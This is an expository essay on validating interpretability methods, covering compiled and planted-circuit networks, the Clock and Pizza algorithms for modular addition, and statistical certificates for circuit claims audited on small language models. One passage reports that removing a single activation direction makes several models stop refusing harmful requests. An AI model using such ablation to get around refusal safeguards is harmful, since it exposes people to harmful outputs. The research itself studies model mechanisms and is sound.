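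Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share directions, whereas features in trained networks often seem to. Lindner and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But even this limited training made the program for sorting numbers an unreliable description of what its network did. The compressed network reached almost perfect accuracy, yet its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network represented each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one seems to have used the size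 of a single quantity.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, chose a circuit first, assigned each of its parts to an attention head or MLP in a larger transformer, and trained the transformer to follow it. Training reduced the weighted sum of three penalties:

- a behaviour penalty, for wrong answers;
- an interchange penalty, for outputs that differ from the circuit's after the same interchange intervention on both;
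- a strictness penalty, for any change in the output after an interchange at a component that has no part in the circuit.

Earlier work used only the behaviour and interchange penalties. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit could still affect the answer, so the network did not really follow the circuit. They added the strictness penalty and trained their main networks until every intervention in a separate validation set had the intended effect. Of the 86 networks in their collection, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified circuit for completing the sentence about John and Mary.

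The planted circuits are guaranteed to be correct only under interchange interventions, on inputs like those in the training data. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The training also does not determine how a component represents its value. If part of a planted circuit carried x + y, a head that held x and y separately could pass every interchange test, just as L could.

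Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and measured how well each method ranked a network's real circuit connections above the others. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and discards those with little effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand and had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

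### An algorithm read from the weights

Networks trained on modular addition are the best-known case of ordinarily trained networks whose algorithm researchers claim to know. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier method that one such network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock algorithm, because it resembles calculating that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network places the numbers around a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs, and reads off the answer at the resulting angle. To add the angles, it has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, which attention allows it to do.

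Zhong and colleagues then trained a similar network with fixed, uniform attention. It could not multiply in this way, and they concluded that it used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, every pair that adds up to 12, such as 5 + 7 or 4 + 8, has its midpoint on the vertical line through the centre. The network can therefore identify the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

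The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a clock. For the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are:

| Sum | Clock score for 12 | Pizza score for 12 |
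|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 + 9 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which lies on the line for every sum, so the Pizza algorithm can't compute the sum from that midpoint. The trained networks reduced such errors by using several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues' networks added numbers modulo 59. The score for the correct answer depended little on the distance between the inputs in the network with ordinary attention, but strongly in the one with fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as good support for it.

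Later work disputes whether these are two different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a related conclusion. On its account, each cluster of neurons favours answers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and clusters with different intervals together single out one answer. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

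Both descriptions may be right, because the shared algorithm is more abstract and leaves out the dependence on distance that distinguishes Clock from Pizza. But anyone using modular addition as a calibration case would have to decide which level of description counts as correct. They would also be checking one interpretation against another, since nobody specified this network's algorithm in advance.

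### From known networks to unknown ones

The argument for calibration runs as follows:

1. The method finds the right mechanism in networks whose mechanism we know.
2. Ordinary trained networks are like those networks in the respects that affect whether the method works.
3. So the method will probably find the right mechanism in ordinary trained networks.

Benchmarks test the first premise directly, but usually for only part of what people want from a method. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Gupta and colleagues' comparison shows whether a method identifies the right connections. They say their benchmark is unsuitable for testing verbal descriptions of what components compute, so a method could score perfectly on it even if the accompanying description of every attention head were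 wrong.

The second premise, that ordinary networks are organised like planted ones, is much weaker. In one example that Gupta and colleagues give, the weights of a network with a planted circuit have a similar distribution to those of a naturally trained one. In 11 tasks, when they ablated the components that ACDC rejected, planted networks also responded more like natural ones than compiled networks did. This makes planted circuits a better test than compiled ones, but two networks can have similar weights overall and still be organised differently. To check that an ordinary network is organised like the planted ones, a researcher would already need to know its mechanism.

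The planted networks also differ from ordinary language networks in known ways. They are very small and perform one task each, whereas a language network performs a great many with the same components. Their training method also removes some of what makes ordinary networks hard to interpret. For example, the interchange penalty would discourage a backup head from compensating for an interchange at a circuit component, because the network's output would then no longer match the circuit's. Ordinary networks are trained without this penalty, and their later heads often do compensate. A method that backup heads easily mislead could therefore do well on the benchmark.

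Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple benchmark network won't give faithful results in a leading language network either. That is usually sensible, but their own results suggest an exception. Their planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every intervention succeeded. This could explain why the simpler gradient method did badly, and it might do better on networks with ordinary gradients.

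*The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong and colleagues, shows that a mechanistic account of one network may not hold for a similar one. The paper's two networks had the same task and nearly the same design, but differed in attention. An account of how one network's scores depend on the inputs would have been wrong for the other.

Researchers can strengthen the second premise by varying one suspected difference at a time. They could plant backup components, give one network several tasks, or force variables to share directions, and see when the method starts to fail. If it works in all these cases, they have more reason to trust it on an ordinary network, although a difference nobody thought of could still matter. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

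A thermometer that works in melting ice also works on a patient because the physics of its liquid is the same in both places. Most interpretability methods lack a comparable theory to explain why success on one network should carry over to another. A proof that a procedure works regardless of the network's mechanism would justify using it on other networks and make the second premise unnecessary.

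### The least a claim can cost

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give such a proof in *Same behavior, different mechanism* for claims that a quantity depending on the network's causal mechanism is greater than some number c. For example, a researcher might claim that interchange interventions on a certain pair of heads change the answer as intended more than 90% of the time.

A certificate is a rule that tells the researcher when she may stop experimenting and assert the claim. It has level α if the chance that it ever leads her to assert a false claim is at most α, whatever the mechanism and however long she continues. The cost of a certificate depends on the information distance from the true mechanism θ to the mechanisms that would make the claim false:

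D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

- a is a kind of experiment, such as an interchange at a given head, and wₐ is the share of trials that the researcher gives to it.
- θ′ is a mechanism under which the claim is false.
- Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of the experiment's outcomes under θ and θ′.
- KL is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable θ makes the outcome.

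D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the false-making mechanism that is hardest to exclude, when the researcher divides her trials in the best way. He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, however much data she collects. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

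log(1/α) / D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 3.0/0.01, or 300 interventions.

One of their experiments comes close to these numbers. The claim was that some set of at most three units in a small network succeeds more than 90% of the time under interchange, and the best set succeeded 94% of the time. This gives

D* = 0.94 · log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

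and a minimum of 293 interventions. The certificate took a median of 1,280, partly because it did not start with the knowledge of which of 42 candidate sets was best. When He and colleagues moved the network closer to the threshold, the cost rose quickly:

| Best set's success rate above 90% | Minimum interventions | Median in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
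| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive.

D* depends on which experiments are available. If a researcher can observe only the sums that the adding network returns, D* is zero for any claim that holds under hypothesis A and fails under B. He and colleagues construct a similar pair of four-unit systems, one with feedback between its units and the other a chain. At a chosen delay, both give the same outputs for the same inputs, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single inner unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

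The two systems differ in integrated information, a quantity that one contested theory identifies with consciousness. He and colleagues chose it because it is hard to measure and can jump suddenly when the mechanism changes slightly. Near such a jump, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still require an enormous number of trials, because a very similar mechanism would make it false. Similarly, the claim that a circuit needs at most three units may be true of a network that would need four if its weights were very slightly different.

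### Thirty networks with perfect accuracy

He and colleagues first tested the theory on networks for which they could calculate every answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached perfect accuracy. They did not write the networks' algorithms, but they could apply every interchange intervention of the relevant kind to every set of units, so they knew each set's exact success rate.

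They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose interchange succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four. Networks with perfect accuracy on the same task therefore differed even in how many units carried the relevant information. In one network, the circuit size fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed at 100%.

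Six versions of GPT-2 small, all at least 98.9% accurate, gave a similar result on the name-completion task. The original needed three of its 144 attention heads, while the five versions trained from different random seeds each needed only two. In the original, the best pair of heads succeeded 47% of the time and the best trio 90.5%. Because the trio was only just above the threshold, certifying it took a median of about 94,000 interventions. The median was 528 for one of the other versions, whose best pair succeeded 96% of the time.

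These exact answers also show that a simpler procedure is unreliable. A researcher could test every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and announce a circuit if any set scores above 90%. With so many candidates, one may pass by luck. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate procedure accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials on the same networks.

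### Audits of language networks

He and colleagues then audited seven language networks with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters (weights), from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families. The tasks were completing names, recalling a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question modelled on one in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 collection. For 16 combinations of network and task, they followed the same steps:

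1. Search for small sets of attention heads that seem to be enough to change the answer.
2. Estimate their success rates in a pilot, usually on 4,000 new pairs of prompts.
3. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted cost of each certificate.
4. Intervene on the network with fresh prompts until the certificate allows the claim or the budget runs out.
5. Check each certified set on thousands of further prompts.

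Certificates supported 220 of the 223 audited claims, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the registered range for 196 of the 220, or 89%. The range was meant to contain 80% of outcomes, so the predictions were slightly too cautious. All 220 certified sets also exceeded their thresholds on the further prompts. The three failures were in the smallest network, at a threshold of 98%, where the most-tested sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. These three audits reached their limit of 200,000 interventions, as expected with success rates so close to the threshold.

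The success rate of 220 out of 223 is weak evidence of how often researchers' ideas about circuits are right, because He and colleagues registered a claim only when the pilot suggested that it was true. Some of the claims also overlap. For each of seven thresholds, He and colleagues registered one claim that at most k heads are enough and another that at most k + 1 are, and the second follows from the first. The result is still good evidence that certificates work and that the resources they need are predictable, which is what the audits were designed to test.

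Showing that no smaller set is enough takes far more interventions than finding one set that works, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a network took between about 700 and 2,600 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 110,000 to 330,000. In 6 of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits were equal, which gave an exact circuit size. For recalling capitals, the smallest circuit had two heads in the Qwen2.5 network with 1.5 billion parameters and three in those with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three networks were at least 99.9% accurate.

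He and colleagues also audited refusal. For each of the five networks that refused most harmful requests, they certified that removing one particular direction from the activations makes the network respond to more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing. Each certificate took 120 to 200 live trials. The networks refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

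### What a certificate covers

A certified claim about a circuit is roughly that, for at least one of the listed sets of attention heads, swapping the set's outputs at the last token makes a particular network prefer the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of the prompt pairs that a particular program generates. The chance of certifying such a claim when it is false is at most 5%. That limit applies to each claim separately, so a researcher who audits hundreds of false claims should expect to certify a few of them.

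"Prefer" means that the network gives one answer a higher score than one alternative, which need not make it the most likely next token. For one network and task, the network preferred the correct answer to the alternative on 98.3% of prompts, but the correct answer was the most likely next token on only 7%. A response counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". The refusal certificates therefore cover only the absence of those phrases, and a network could avoid them all without giving a harmful answer.

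The certificate does not cover what a component means. In the adding network, a researcher could certify that hypothesis A predicts more than 90% of random interchanges at L. If A is right every time, D* is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and she needs at least 29 interventions. But the same claim is true if L holds x and y separately. If she only swaps the whole of L and reads the output, D* is zero for the claim that L carries the sum itself. To certify that claim, she would also have to compare the activations at L on different inputs.

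This limit also explains why the guarantee is strong. Elsewhere, a researcher has to worry about rival mechanisms she hasn't thought of. A claim about a success rate avoids this problem because every possible mechanism either succeeds more than 90% of the time or doesn't, and the certificate controls the error for all those that don't. Because the claim holds whichever mechanism produces that rate, it can't be used to identify the mechanism.

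A certified set does not have to be a complete mechanism either. According to the published circuit for this task, the three heads that were enough in GPT-2 small belong to a group whose output determines which name later heads avoid. Those later heads, which raise the score of the right name, are not in the set, but they still operate after the swap, as do the MLPs and everything at earlier tokens. Presenting the three heads as the way GPT-2 completes names would leave out most of the published circuit.

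He and colleagues themselves slightly overstate their result when they write that two hundred trials certify that refusals "depend on one direction". The trials show that removing one direction is enough to stop the refusals, but removing a different one might have the same effect. SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters refused 48% of harmful requests before a direction was removed and none afterwards. But no candidate direction, when added, made the network refuse even half of the harmless requests.

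The certificates apply only to prompts like the ones the researcher tested, though they don't require ordinary networks to resemble small ones. The name-completion prompts came from twelve templates, and the prompts about capitals came from six templates and 67 countries. The network may use other heads for prompts worded differently. The researcher can widen the claim by drawing prompts from a broader source and rerunning the audit, and the certificate will then cover whatever that source can produce.
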